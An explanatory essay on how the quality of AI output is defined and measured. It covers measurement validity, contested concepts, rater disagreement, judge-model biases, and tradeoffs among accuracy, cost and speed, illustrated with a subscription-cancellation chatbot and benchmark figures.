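# What counts as quality in AI output, and how the choice of definition can be gamed

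## What is being judged when an AI system's output is called good?

The output quality of an artificial intelligence system is how good its answers, summaries, code or other products are. Developers, buyers, researchers and regulators regularly make claims about it, mostly by comparing one model with another. Every such claim depends on a definition of "good", and most tasks allow several sensible ones. A small example from customer support shows where these definitions lead to different judgments.

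Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot how to cancel a subscription, and the chatbot can send one of three replies: the link, the guide, or the offer. The link is only a link to the cancellation page. The guide explains each step, from the account menu to the final confirmation. The offer contains the same steps but opens with three months at half price for customers who stay. None of the replies contains an error, and a patient reader could cancel with any of them.

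The two customers and the company agree on the facts but rank the link, the guide and the offer differently. A customer who is in a hurry and knows the website wants the link, would put up with the guide, and finds the offer a nuisance. A customer who has already got lost on the site wants the guide first, then the offer, because it at least includes the steps, and the link last. The company puts the offer first because some customers will take the discount and stay. It prefers the guide to the link because customers who get stuck phone the support desk, which costs money.

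The offer is a realistic reply. Tom's Guide's *I used AI to trigger subscription discounts* describes clicking through to cancel and finding that many services offered a free month, a price cut or a special plan before the last screen. That customer wanted a discount and would presumably have ranked the offer first, so the company and the customer can prefer the same reply. AI developers have to plan for such mixed interests. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduces the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It lists the needs of users and of developers (the businesses that build products on the models) among the document's aims, and acknowledges that the objectives sometimes conflict, in which case a chain of command applies.

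There is also some evidence for the hurried and the confused customer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, gave thirteen users of a business software platform timed exam questions and two versions of an AI assistant. One version adapted to the user's expertise, giving novices longer answers with examples and step-by-step directions. On the timed questions, the five novices scored a little higher with the adapted version (56% against 49%), but participants as a whole reported more mental load and frustration with it. Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit and picked the adapted one as more helpful 79% of the time. This is weak evidence, because only four people took part and each judged only three or four queries, but the pattern fits the chatbot example.

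Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) found similar evidence in a far larger dataset. For *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, they analysed 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. With accuracy held equal, the average user preferred longer answers, but an estimated 9% of users preferred shorter ones. The 9% figure comes from a statistical model that assumes tastes follow a bell curve, and Fradkin and colleagues note that some of the variation may come from the same person wanting different things on different occasions.

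### The basic terms

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. A quality criterion is a specific way in which its output can be better or worse. For the cancellation replies, the criteria might include whether the link works, whether any step is missing, and how long the customer takes to finish. A metric is a rule that turns outputs into a number, such as the percentage of replies with a working link. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks plus a metric. Five hundred cancellation questions scored by that percentage would be a benchmark, and anyone could use it to compare two chatbots.

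The machine-learning author Raschka recommends checking outputs directly wherever the result is verifiable, using an exact match for a short factual answer or automated tests for code. Cancellation replies are harder to check because many different replies could be acceptable. An evaluator could write a reference answer and count how many of its words each reply shares, but a good reply may be worded differently, and a bad one may copy most of the reference answer while missing what the customer asked.

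Evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an output. Microsoft's *Define good output quality* contains a simple one. The grader first checks whether the output is grounded, meaning that the available information supports it, and only then looks at completeness, relevance, usefulness and transparency about uncertainty. In Microsoft's example, meeting notes record a discussion about delaying a launch, but no decision yet. A summary that reports the delay as decided and assigns the follow-up to Alex, whom the notes never mention, fails the first check, however useful it looks. Microsoft also warns against using the same criteria for everything, since a summary should preserve what people said, while a recommendation should help somebody decide.

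People are slow and expensive at applying the rubric, and they tend to disagree, so evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, automatic grading is increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities. Raschka points out that a judge model may favour longer answers, a particular style, or text that resembles its own, and that it can miss the same error as the model under test. A judge model that favours length would rank the offer above the link because the offer is longer, regardless of what any customer needs.

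The last term is proxy: something an evaluator measures in place of what they care about, because they cannot measure the latter directly. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, give the example of a team that wants to predict which patients have the greatest "healthcare need" and uses the cost of their care instead. Cost is on record and need is not, but a sick patient who cannot get to a doctor costs very little. The subscription company might count a reply as successful if the customer does not write again within a day. Satisfied customers do not write again. Neither do customers who give up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation adds to this risk, because it pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. (A further problem, Goodhart's law, begins once somebody makes the proxy a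 target, since a measure tends to lose its value when people or systems aim at it.)

### The output and the service

A customer receives a reply as part of a service, which has a speed and a cost as well as an output. The same guide, word for word, might arrive in two seconds or forty and cost the company a tenth of a cent or ten cents, but the text is equally good in each case. Raschka advises evaluators to track delay and running cost separately from response quality, because a slower model may score better simply by using much more computation.

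A study by Fradkin and colleagues shows what is left out when only the answers are judged. In one of their simulations, a program collects an answer from each of ten models and passes on the one that best fits the user's tastes. Users prefer that answer to the best single model's answer 65% of the time. But generating ten answers to send one costs more and takes longer, and the study measured neither cost nor time.

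People using a system do not experience its output and its service separately. Li and colleagues suspect that both the length of the adapted answers and the wait for them added to participants' mental load and frustration, but their study design does not show how much each contributed. Two kinds of speed are also easy to confuse. The wait before a reply appears is part of the service, but the time a customer then needs to finish cancelling depends largely on what the reply contains, so it can serve as a criterion of the reply's quality.

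### From a broad concept to a number

Political scientists have been arguing for decades about how to measure things like democracy, which everyone has a view on and nobody can read off a dial. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, sorted that work into four levels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapted the scheme to AI. It runs from a broad concept, with all the meanings people attach to it, to a working definition, which narrows the concept to something explicit; then to an instrument, the procedure that produces numbers; and finally to the measurements themselves. (Wallach and colleagues call the top two levels the background concept and the systematized concept.)

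In the chatbot example, the broad concept is a good reply to a customer who wants to cancel. It includes correctness, brevity, clarity, courtesy, honesty about the customer's options, and, for the company, the effect on revenue. Nobody can measure all of these at once, partly because some of them conflict.

The company has to choose a working definition. Suppose it defines a good reply by how far a customer who has decided to cancel can do so using the reply alone. Wallach and colleagues say a working definition must also connect the concept to things that can be observed and state how to combine those observations. The company therefore checks whether the reply leads to the right page, whether it includes every step the customer must take, and whether it avoids delaying the customer before the first step. Each feature is worth one point, so a reply scores between zero and three.

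The instrument is whatever does the counting. The company could ask support staff to read the replies, or give a judge model a rubric with three yes-or-no questions. Either way, it has to make further choices, such as who the graders are, what examples they see, and what happens when two disagree. It also has to decide which conversations to grade. If it samples only chats in which the customer stayed to the end, it leaves out people who quit in irritation, so the customers in the sample will be more satisfied than customers overall.

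The company then assigns scores. The guide gets a three. The link gets a two because it omits the steps, and the offer gets a two because the discount comes first. Suppose the company grades two versions of its chatbot on two hundred conversations each, and the old version averages 2.1 and the new one 2.6. The company can now say that the new version is better at letting determined customers leave, but it has no grounds yet for saying that it is better overall. Adcock and Collier insist that a score has meaning only in relation to the working definition behind it.

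### Two different disputes

Adcock and Collier imagine a researcher who objects that Mexico, before the opposition won the presidency in 2000, scored five out of ten on an indicator of democracy. The researcher could mean that the indicator poorly captures the study's own definition of democracy, or that the definition itself is wrong because it leaves out, say, social and economic equality. Better data might resolve the first objection but cannot resolve the second.

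The chatbot scores invite the same two complaints. A sales manager might reasonably dispute the working definition because it assumes the customer's mind is made up, when some customers are leaving over the price and would welcome a discount. An engineer might accept the definition but dispute the instrument, because the judge model has been giving full marks to guides that mention a menu item the website dropped last month. Letting the judge see the current site or checking a sample of its grades by hand could fix the engineer's problem, but it wouldn't address the sales manager's. The arguments over rankings, combined scores and slanted comparisons in the sections that follow depend on keeping these two disputes separate.

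Debating the definition and checking the measurement also call for different people. Anyone with a stake in the result can join the debate about the definition, including customers who cannot read the grading code. Wallach and colleagues regard this as a main benefit of separating the two, and their running example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might object that the definition fails to count calling them "inspirational", an omission that specialists could easily overlook. An auditor might find a bug that drops one category from the total. The auditor is protecting construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept its makers say it captures, and there are established tests for it.

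AI evaluators often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument without a working definition. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both relied on paid online workers, who had to use their own ideas of what a stereotype is, for instance on whether a true generalisation counts as one. Without a written definition, it is impossible to tell whether a dispute is about the definition or the instrument. If the company's judge model scores the guide higher but customers give the link more thumbs-up clicks, one of the instruments may be faulty, or both may be working properly and measuring different things.

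Writing the definition down is hard, which is probably part of why people skip it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft detailed definitions of hate-based rhetoric in two ways, and recast a published definition in the same format. An expert spent about fifteen hours reviewing all three versions and gave each one out of five for clarity. The format may have made the published definition less clear, since it was originally written as ordinary prose, and only one expert gave these scores. Still, the paper makes a good case for writing definitions down, because others can then ask whether the definition is the right one and whether the measurement instrument follows it.

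Moving down through the four levels in order is also an idealisation. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who mostly worked upwards from the data they had and switched targets when the first proved too hard to predict. Wallach and colleagues accept that people will move back and forth between levels, and Adcock and Collier's version of the scheme has arrows in both directions. A company that starts from its chat logs can still write down afterwards what its metric is supposed to measure.

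Adcock and Collier describe the choice of definition as real but limited, because people in a field share a rough sense of what a concept can mean, and anyone who strays outside it risks being misunderstood or ignored. They advise researchers to defend a definition by its purpose and to drop claims about what the word "really" means. The subscription company could reasonably defend "keeps the most customers" as a definition of a good reply for forecasting revenue, but would have a much harder time defending it to the customer who asked how to cancel.

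## Why do informed people disagree about what quality is?

Some disputes about quality end when somebody checks a fact. If a support chatbot sends a customer to a cancellation page that no longer exists, nobody will defend the reply. But the hurried customer and the subscription company can agree on every fact about the discount offer and still rank it differently. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some disputes can go on forever without anyone being confused or dishonest, and he tried to work out which concepts produce them. In Gallie's opening example, people can test a painting to settle whether the artist used oils, but they may know all there is to know about the paint and still disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, because they disagree about what "work of art" covers.

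### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie imagines a sport, something like skittles, in which teams bowl at targets and the champion is the team that plays best. There are no scores or judges. One team relies mainly on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin, though every bowl needs a little of each. The team with the largest and loudest following counts as champion for the time being, while followers of the other teams keep calling their own side the true champions and trying to win people over.

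A concept must meet four conditions before people can contest it in this way. (I) It must express approval of some achievement. (II) The achievement must have several parts, even though people value it as a whole. (III) People must be able to rank those parts differently in importance without talking nonsense. (IV) The achievement must be open, meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as doing it well in ways nobody can predict. Gallie adds a fifth condition about the people who use the word. (V) Each side must know that others dispute its use and have some grasp of their criteria.

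The quality of AI output easily meets the first three conditions. Calling a reply good praises it, a good reply has many parts, and different people ranked the link, the guide and the offer in three different orders. Quality is also open. A chatbot with access to the customer's account could cancel the subscription itself, and the best reply may then be one line of confirmation, which someone comparing links with guides would have had no reason to consider. Condition (V) holds only some of the time. The company surely knows that some customers resent the offer, but researchers sometimes use one word for several criteria without noticing, which is confusion rather than a recognized disagreement.

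Gallie expected critics to say that all such disputes are muddles. They might say that the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers are playing two different games, and would stop arguing if each game had its own name. He therefore adds two conditions to separate a contested concept from a confused one. Condition VI is that all sides trace their use of the word to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an earlier team that everyone agrees showed how to play. Condition VII is that competition between the sides plausibly keeps the exemplar's achievement alive and develops it as well as circumstances allow. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends Gallie's theory and treats the shared exemplar as the key to it, although other interpreters give that condition less weight.

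AI output as a whole does not easily meet condition (VI), because a poem, a tax calculation and a software patch have no common ancestor. Gallie faced the same problem with art, which has many independent traditions, and replied that in an intelligent discussion it is fairly easy to see which tradition people have in mind. His reply works for AI output if we consider each task separately. Translators, support staff and researchers all have examples of good human work, and evaluators sometimes write such examples into a rubric. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The human graders' rubric tied the top score, a five, to the standard of a proposal from a full-time researcher in the field.

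The subscription company is a harder case, because a sales manager who calls the offer a good reply is probably thinking of good salesmanship, while the customer is thinking of good service. They may be using different concepts, and Gallie accepts that some endless disputes are simply conflicts of interest. So "quality", applied to AI output in general, seems to cover many contested concepts, roughly one for each kind of work, along with some conflicts of interest and some confusion.

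Condition (VII) is the hardest to check. Rivalry between people who prize brevity and people who prize completeness may have produced better chatbots, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. Gallie says that competition may do more harm than good, or may even wreck the activity it was supposed to improve. He also concedes that none of his own examples, which include art, democracy and social justice, fits all seven conditions exactly, so an imperfect fit is only a weak objection to applying his account to AI output.

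Even if no general principle can settle these disputes, Gallie thinks they are worth arguing because an argument can win over someone who is wavering. He imagines a supporter who narrowly favours one team, sees a rival team do something that brings out what was best in the original style of play, and changes sides. Firmer supporters of the first team see the same performance and stay loyal, but they can admit that it counts for something. It carries less weight with followers of teams whose styles are less similar, and it is decisive only for the wavering supporter.

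Baig and colleagues recorded roughly this exchange between two researchers. One had ranked proposal A first because it was a simple, foundational step, while the other preferred proposal C because A lacked novelty. After they talked, neither reversed their order, but the researcher who favoured A gave the two proposals equal scores and still nominally ranked A first.

### Whose requirements count?

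Manufacturers argued about quality long before AI developers did. In *What Does "Product Quality" Really Mean?* (1984), David Garvin of Harvard Business School sorted the definitions then in use into five approaches, which differ in what they measure and whose requirements they put first.

The transcendent approach treats quality as an excellence that people learn to recognise through experience but cannot define, which in practice leaves connoisseurs to decide. The product-based approach measures the amount of some ingredient, such as butterfat in ice cream. An AI developer who counts the sources cited in a research summary does something similar, and whoever chose to count sources sets the requirement. The user-based approach judges quality by what users want. Garvin saw that users want different things, so somebody still has to decide how to combine their wants.

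The manufacturing-based approach defines quality as conformance to a specification. By this definition, a cheap car built exactly to its design has as much quality as a luxury car built exactly to its own, and the designer sets the requirements. The value-based approach defines quality as good performance at an acceptable price. Garvin's example is a $500 running shoe, which would not count as a quality product however well made, because few people would buy it. Here the buyer sets the requirements, and the buyer may not be the user, as when a company pays for a chatbot that its customers have to deal with.

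Garvin thought firms needed several approaches to quality, and should move from the user's view to the designer's and then to the factory's as a product went from market research into production. He also warned that marketing and manufacturing departments would clash if each treated its own view as complete. AI companies divide labour the same way, so they probably have the same disagreement.

The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for quality management, defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. A requirement is a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". Price does not count because it is not an inherent characteristic. Under this definition, disagreements about quality become disagreements about requirements, which, according to the standard, can come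 from different interested parties.

For the cancellation reply, the company may state that the chatbot should try to keep customers. The customer's wish to leave quickly is generally implied, and any consumer law that requires easy cancellation is obligatory. ISO 9000 gives the parties shared terms for these three kinds of requirement, but no way to rank the first two.

### What language researchers have measured

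In research on language technology, much of the disagreement about quality is confusion over names. For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed two decades of papers from two conferences on computer-generated text. They found 478 human evaluations of output in 165 papers. The papers used 204 names for what they were measuring, but Howcroft and colleagues could find only 71 distinct criteria behind those names. For 279 of the evaluations, the paper didn't define what was being measured.

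The figure of 71 also depends on judgement. In a trial on ten other papers, even the five annotators who agreed best with everyone else scored only 0.25 for agreement on the criterion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Howcroft and colleagues tightened their instructions afterwards, but clearer instructions can hardly help annotators recover a definition that the original researchers never wrote down.

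Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations*, brought the work up to date and widened it from text generation to natural language processing (NLP), the whole field of software that handles human language. They added 455 evaluations from 120 papers published between 2022 and 2024. That made 933 evaluation experiments in total, from which they derived 114 standard criteria, each with a name and a definition. (A longer version of the paper, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (2025), has 111.)

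Belz and colleagues open with three papers from 2020 that all report on "fluency". The first team says only that it judged the fluency of questions. The second defines fluent text as grammatical and syntactically well formed, and the third requires it to be grammatical and make logical sense. The sentence "To cancel your subscription, first finish cancelling it" is fluent by the second team's definition but not by the third's, and nobody can tell how the first team would judge it. Belz and colleagues conclude that the first paper measured fluency, the second grammaticality, and the third grammaticality plus coherence. It is therefore unsafe to claim that one system is more fluent than another if the results come from different papers.

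Evaluations that look different can also measure the same thing. Belz and colleagues ignore the details of the set-up and ask what makes one system better than another in a given experiment. One team timed eight people booking flights through a dialogue system, and another timed 200 people doing difficult web searches with two search algorithms. In both experiments the better system is the one that lets people finish sooner, so both measure task completion speed.

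Belz and colleagues divide their criteria into correctness, goodness and features. Correctness criteria, such as spelling, rest on errors that an evaluator can count, so everyone knows in advance that the best possible result is no errors. Goodness criteria, such as clarity or how human a text sounds, also run from worse to better, but normally no one can state the conditions under which a text could not be improved.

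Whether more or less of a feature is better depends on what the output is for. Text should be simple if the system rewrites documents for easy reading, and perhaps less simple if it writes stories. If a system has to write for a particular reading age, its text can be too simple or too complex.

This division partly explains the disagreements. If two graders differ over a spelling score, they can check it by recounting the errors. Graders who differ over clarity both want a clear text, even if they cannot say how clear it is. With a feature, they may want opposite things and both be right. Length is like a feature in the cancellation example, because the hurried customer wants less text and the lost customer wants more.

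Belz and colleagues also sort criteria by frame of reference, meaning what an evaluator has to look at besides the output.

| Frame of reference | What the evaluator needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output in its own right | Only the outputs | Readers rate how fluent a text is |
| The output relative to the input | Outputs and inputs | A grader checks whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning |
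| The output relative to target outputs | Outputs and sample answers | BLEU, a metric for how closely wording overlaps with reference texts |
| The output relative to something outside the system | For instance, users and a task for them to do | A researcher times people as they complete the task |

A reply can do well in one frame and badly in another. A cancellation guide may be well written and closely match the sample answer, yet leave customers stuck because the company has since redesigned its website. Belz and colleagues doubt that a higher BLEU score would help a company choose between two systems, because it shows only that one system's outputs are more like the samples.

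The taxonomy records what researchers have measured, which may not be what users need. It excludes efficiency, as well as social, legal and ethical matters such as bias and the responsible treatment of users. Belz and colleagues suggest separate taxonomies for those. Someone who thinks bias makes an answer bad would count it as part of quality, so even a careful list of criteria depends on a disputable choice about what quality includes.

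Benchmarks have a similar problem with definitions. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them recent. About 78% included a definition of what they were meant to measure. The reviewers considered 52% of those definitions widely agreed and the rest contested, because the concept, such as "harmlessness", has either many possible definitions or no clear one. These figures suggest that about four benchmarks in ten have a widely agreed definition. The reviewers also found that 61% treated their subject as a composite of several abilities, which is close to Gallie's second condition.

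These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance, so experts differ somewhat even about what a benchmark paper contains. Bean and colleagues also use "contested" more loosely than Gallie does, because they include concepts that nobody has yet defined.

### How far do raters disagree?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of AI responses. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two responses directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response's helpfulness out of five, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone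 was indifferent or nearly so. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

Raw agreement can mislead because two people who guess will often match. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of judgements that match and pₑ is the share expected to match by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If two raters agree on 90% of outputs and each passes half of them, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

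Specialists can also disagree about quality. In *TASTE*, ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded AI-written proposals, with four of them scoring each proposal. Working alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Discussion did not help in every case. Overall, the revised judgements agreed with those of researchers outside the conversation 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, compared with 59% for strongly confident judgements before it. The 68% figure is based on just 65 comparisons.

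The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would match those labels 77% of the time. They drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, then checked which proposal scored higher. In a blog post about the benchmark, Baig and colleagues (2026) report that a more conventional comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Both figures describe pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear winner, so they are a poor guide to how often safety researchers agree in general. The 53% is probably closer.

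Other recent studies of research ideas found more agreement than that, but still not a lot. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together exactly. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and the correlation was 0.56. The experts in *InsightPro* agreed least about soundness. This is some evidence that disagreement isn't mostly about taste, since soundness seems more like a matter of fact than novelty or importance does.

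*IdeaScientist* also reports that the scores of the best three judge models correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts' scores, and concludes that such models are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment. The comparison slightly favors the models, because an average is less noisy than one person's scores and therefore easier to match. If a third expert's scores correlated at 0.56 with those of each of the first two, they would correlate at about 0.63 with the average.

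### Separating mistakes from different standards

A disagreement rate does not show whether somebody made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention, unclear instructions and other errors, from signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Noise is a reason to repair the procedure, but signal is worth recording because removing it would discard information about what people want.

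*Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation in ratings. A tired rater's misclicks follow no particular pattern, but a rater who prefers the shorter answer week after week is applying a standard that a researcher can learn to predict. Consistency does not prove that the standard is legitimate, because a rater who has misunderstood the instructions may also be consistent.

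Zhang and colleagues labelled the causes of sampled disagreements in their two datasets, allowing more than one cause per case. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, raters disagreed when two models were asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one wrote 356 words of considerations while the other wrote 53. Formatting contributed to 20% of cases in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%. In one ambiguous request, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described what such a server does and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request.

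Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases, and even these are not all rater mistakes. A rater may miss a false statement by mistake, or may see it and decide that it hardly matters, which is closer to applying a standard. Zhang and colleagues agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa just under 0.6), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, they are probably right that most of the disagreement reflects individual preference.

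Developers often combine ratings by majority vote and use the result to train a reward model, a program that scores a language model's responses during training. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed, so the scores did not reflect the minority's standard.

Among experts, the balance between mistakes and differing standards looks different. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work; and in 6%, the text had confused both. Better reading and clearer writing might have removed these disagreements, about a third of the total. In another 21%, the researchers weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently,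 which is almost exactly what Gallie's third condition describes.

In the largest category, at 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Neither had made a mistake on the evidence available, and they may have shared the same idea of a good proposal. An experiment could eventually show who was right, but the grader has to give a score now. This may also be part of why the *InsightPro* experts found soundness so difficult, though the study did not test it.

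Judge models can also apply the wrong standard, even when the rubric states the right one. Under the *TASTE* rubric, graders were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models saw the same rubric, but their written explanations suggest that they based 42% of their predictions on the question when it had prompted both proposals. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though the sample was only 18 pairs.

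### Does contested mean arbitrary?

People who disagree about how to rank good outputs can still agree that some outputs are bad, so quality is not just whatever anybody says it is, even if experts working alone barely beat a coin toss. Suppose the chatbot had a fourth reply, with a broken link, two missing steps, a long apology and no discount. The hurried customer, the lost customer and the company would all put it last. An output that is worse than another on every criterion anybody defends is called dominated, and it ranks below the other however the criteria are weighted. Belz and colleagues make a similar point about single criteria when they say that it is hard to imagine wanting a translation system to be less accurate.

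Agreement also rises when the difference between outputs is large. When Baig and colleagues kept only pairs scored at least two points apart, agreement with strongly confident researchers rose from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question. The 83% comes from fewer than twenty comparisons, but pairs from different questions showed the same rise in a larger sample. If scores were arbitrary, a wide gap in one person's scores would not help predict anyone else's.

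Narrow questions also help graders agree. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems for robots and other physical machines handle risk, had two experts independently mark 400 responses on separate points, including whether the response had found the source of the risk and whether its next action was acceptable. Kappa was between 0.97 and 1.00 on every point, which is almost perfect agreement. But somebody had already decided which points mattered and what would count as acceptable, and people can still dispute those decisions.

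The sceptic is right about close cases. If one output is clearer and another more complete, and neither contains a serious error, there may be no fact about which is better until somebody says what the output is for. Close cases are also common in practice, because developers and buyers need benchmarks to choose between two good systems, and seldom to reject a chatbot whose links are broken. The choice of standard is most likely to decide the winner in these close comparisons.

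## How do accuracy, speed, cost and helpfulness pull against one another?

Close comparisons between systems get harder when they include cost and speed as well as the output. More computation usually produces better answers, but it costs more and takes longer. A system that attempts every question will also make mistakes that a more cautious one would avoid by saying it does not know. So people who agree about which answer is best can still disagree about which system to use.

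### When one system simply wins

An option is dominated by another if it is worse in at least one respect and better in none. The cancellation reply with the broken link was dominated as a piece of text. The same test works for whole systems if speed or price is one of the respects compared.

One model can be both more accurate and faster than another. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which a model operates a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On these two measures, users should choose Astra whether they care more about speed or accuracy, so they don't need to agree on how to weigh one against the other.

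That conclusion covers only score and time. OpenAI does not compare the two models' cost per task, and if Sol were cheaper, it would no longer be dominated. A firm with a thousand routine forms to fill in and no deadline might then reasonably prefer it. The times are also simulated, and the scores come from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, with partial credit for incomplete work.

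Many published results report scores without speed. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a newer version of the benchmark, but gives no times. A reader cannot tell whether Fable beats Astra on both score and speed or scores higher but is slower.

### The Pareto frontier

The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Moving from one option on the frontier to another means gaining in one respect and losing in another.

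In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, published figures that show a frontier of this kind. The figures come from its Intelligence Index, a composite score that by then was weighted heavily toward agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

| Model | Index score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
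| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |

None of these four dominates another, because each higher score comes at a higher cost, but the price per point varies widely. Moving from DeepSeek to GPT-5.5 adds eleven points for 95 cents. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 adds one more point for another 79 cents and raises the average task time from 3.7 to 6.4 minutes. The frontier doesn't show whether that last point is worth the extra money and time to a buyer.

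Newer models have since moved the frontier. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, which scored about 50 at roughly $0.028 per task on one of Artificial Analysis's charts. On those numbers it dominates V4 Pro. The chart has a dotted "Pareto line" and a green box labelled "most attractive quadrant". The line follows from the data once the axes are fixed, but drawing the box also requires a judgment about how cheap and how capable a model must be to count as attractive.

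### What a cost per task includes

AI companies mostly charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Token prices can mislead buyers because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis argues for comparing cost per task instead. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which may cost five times as much per token as Opus but makes up much of the difference by solving the same problem with fewer tokens. Token use also affects speed. In June figures from Artificial Analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes per task, about twice as long as Claude Opus 4.8, because it wrote more.

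Even cost per task depends on the averaging method. In June, Artificial Analysis divided the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. By August, it was averaging the cost within each evaluation and then weighting those averages as it weights the scores. Suppose an index has two equally weighted evaluations, one with 900 tasks at 10 cents each and one with 100 tasks at $5 each. The June method gives 59 cents per task and the August method gives $2.55. Both averages are correct, but they measure different things, so comparing V4 Flash's cost with V4 Pro's June figure is risky.

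The reported figures also leave out some costs and time. The June time per task counted only the time the model spent generating text. For GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, the cost covers calls to the model under test but not preparing the files or recognising the text in them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The time is estimated from the number of tokens and the model's speed. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a law firm processing its own documents would pay more and wait longer. Speed also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI credits a 1.9-fold gain in speed on another computer-use benchmark to GPT-6 Astra together with an update to Codex, the program that runs it.

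Finally, an average cost per task includes the tasks that fail. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success, while one that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $1.67 per success. This comparison holds only if the user notices each failure, can try again, and suffers no harm in the meantime.

### Paying for speed

Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price, at $16 per million tokens read and $80 per million written instead of $8 and $40. Neither mode is better on both speed and price, so choosing between them requires a value judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls fast mode "a remarkably good deal", which is true for some users.

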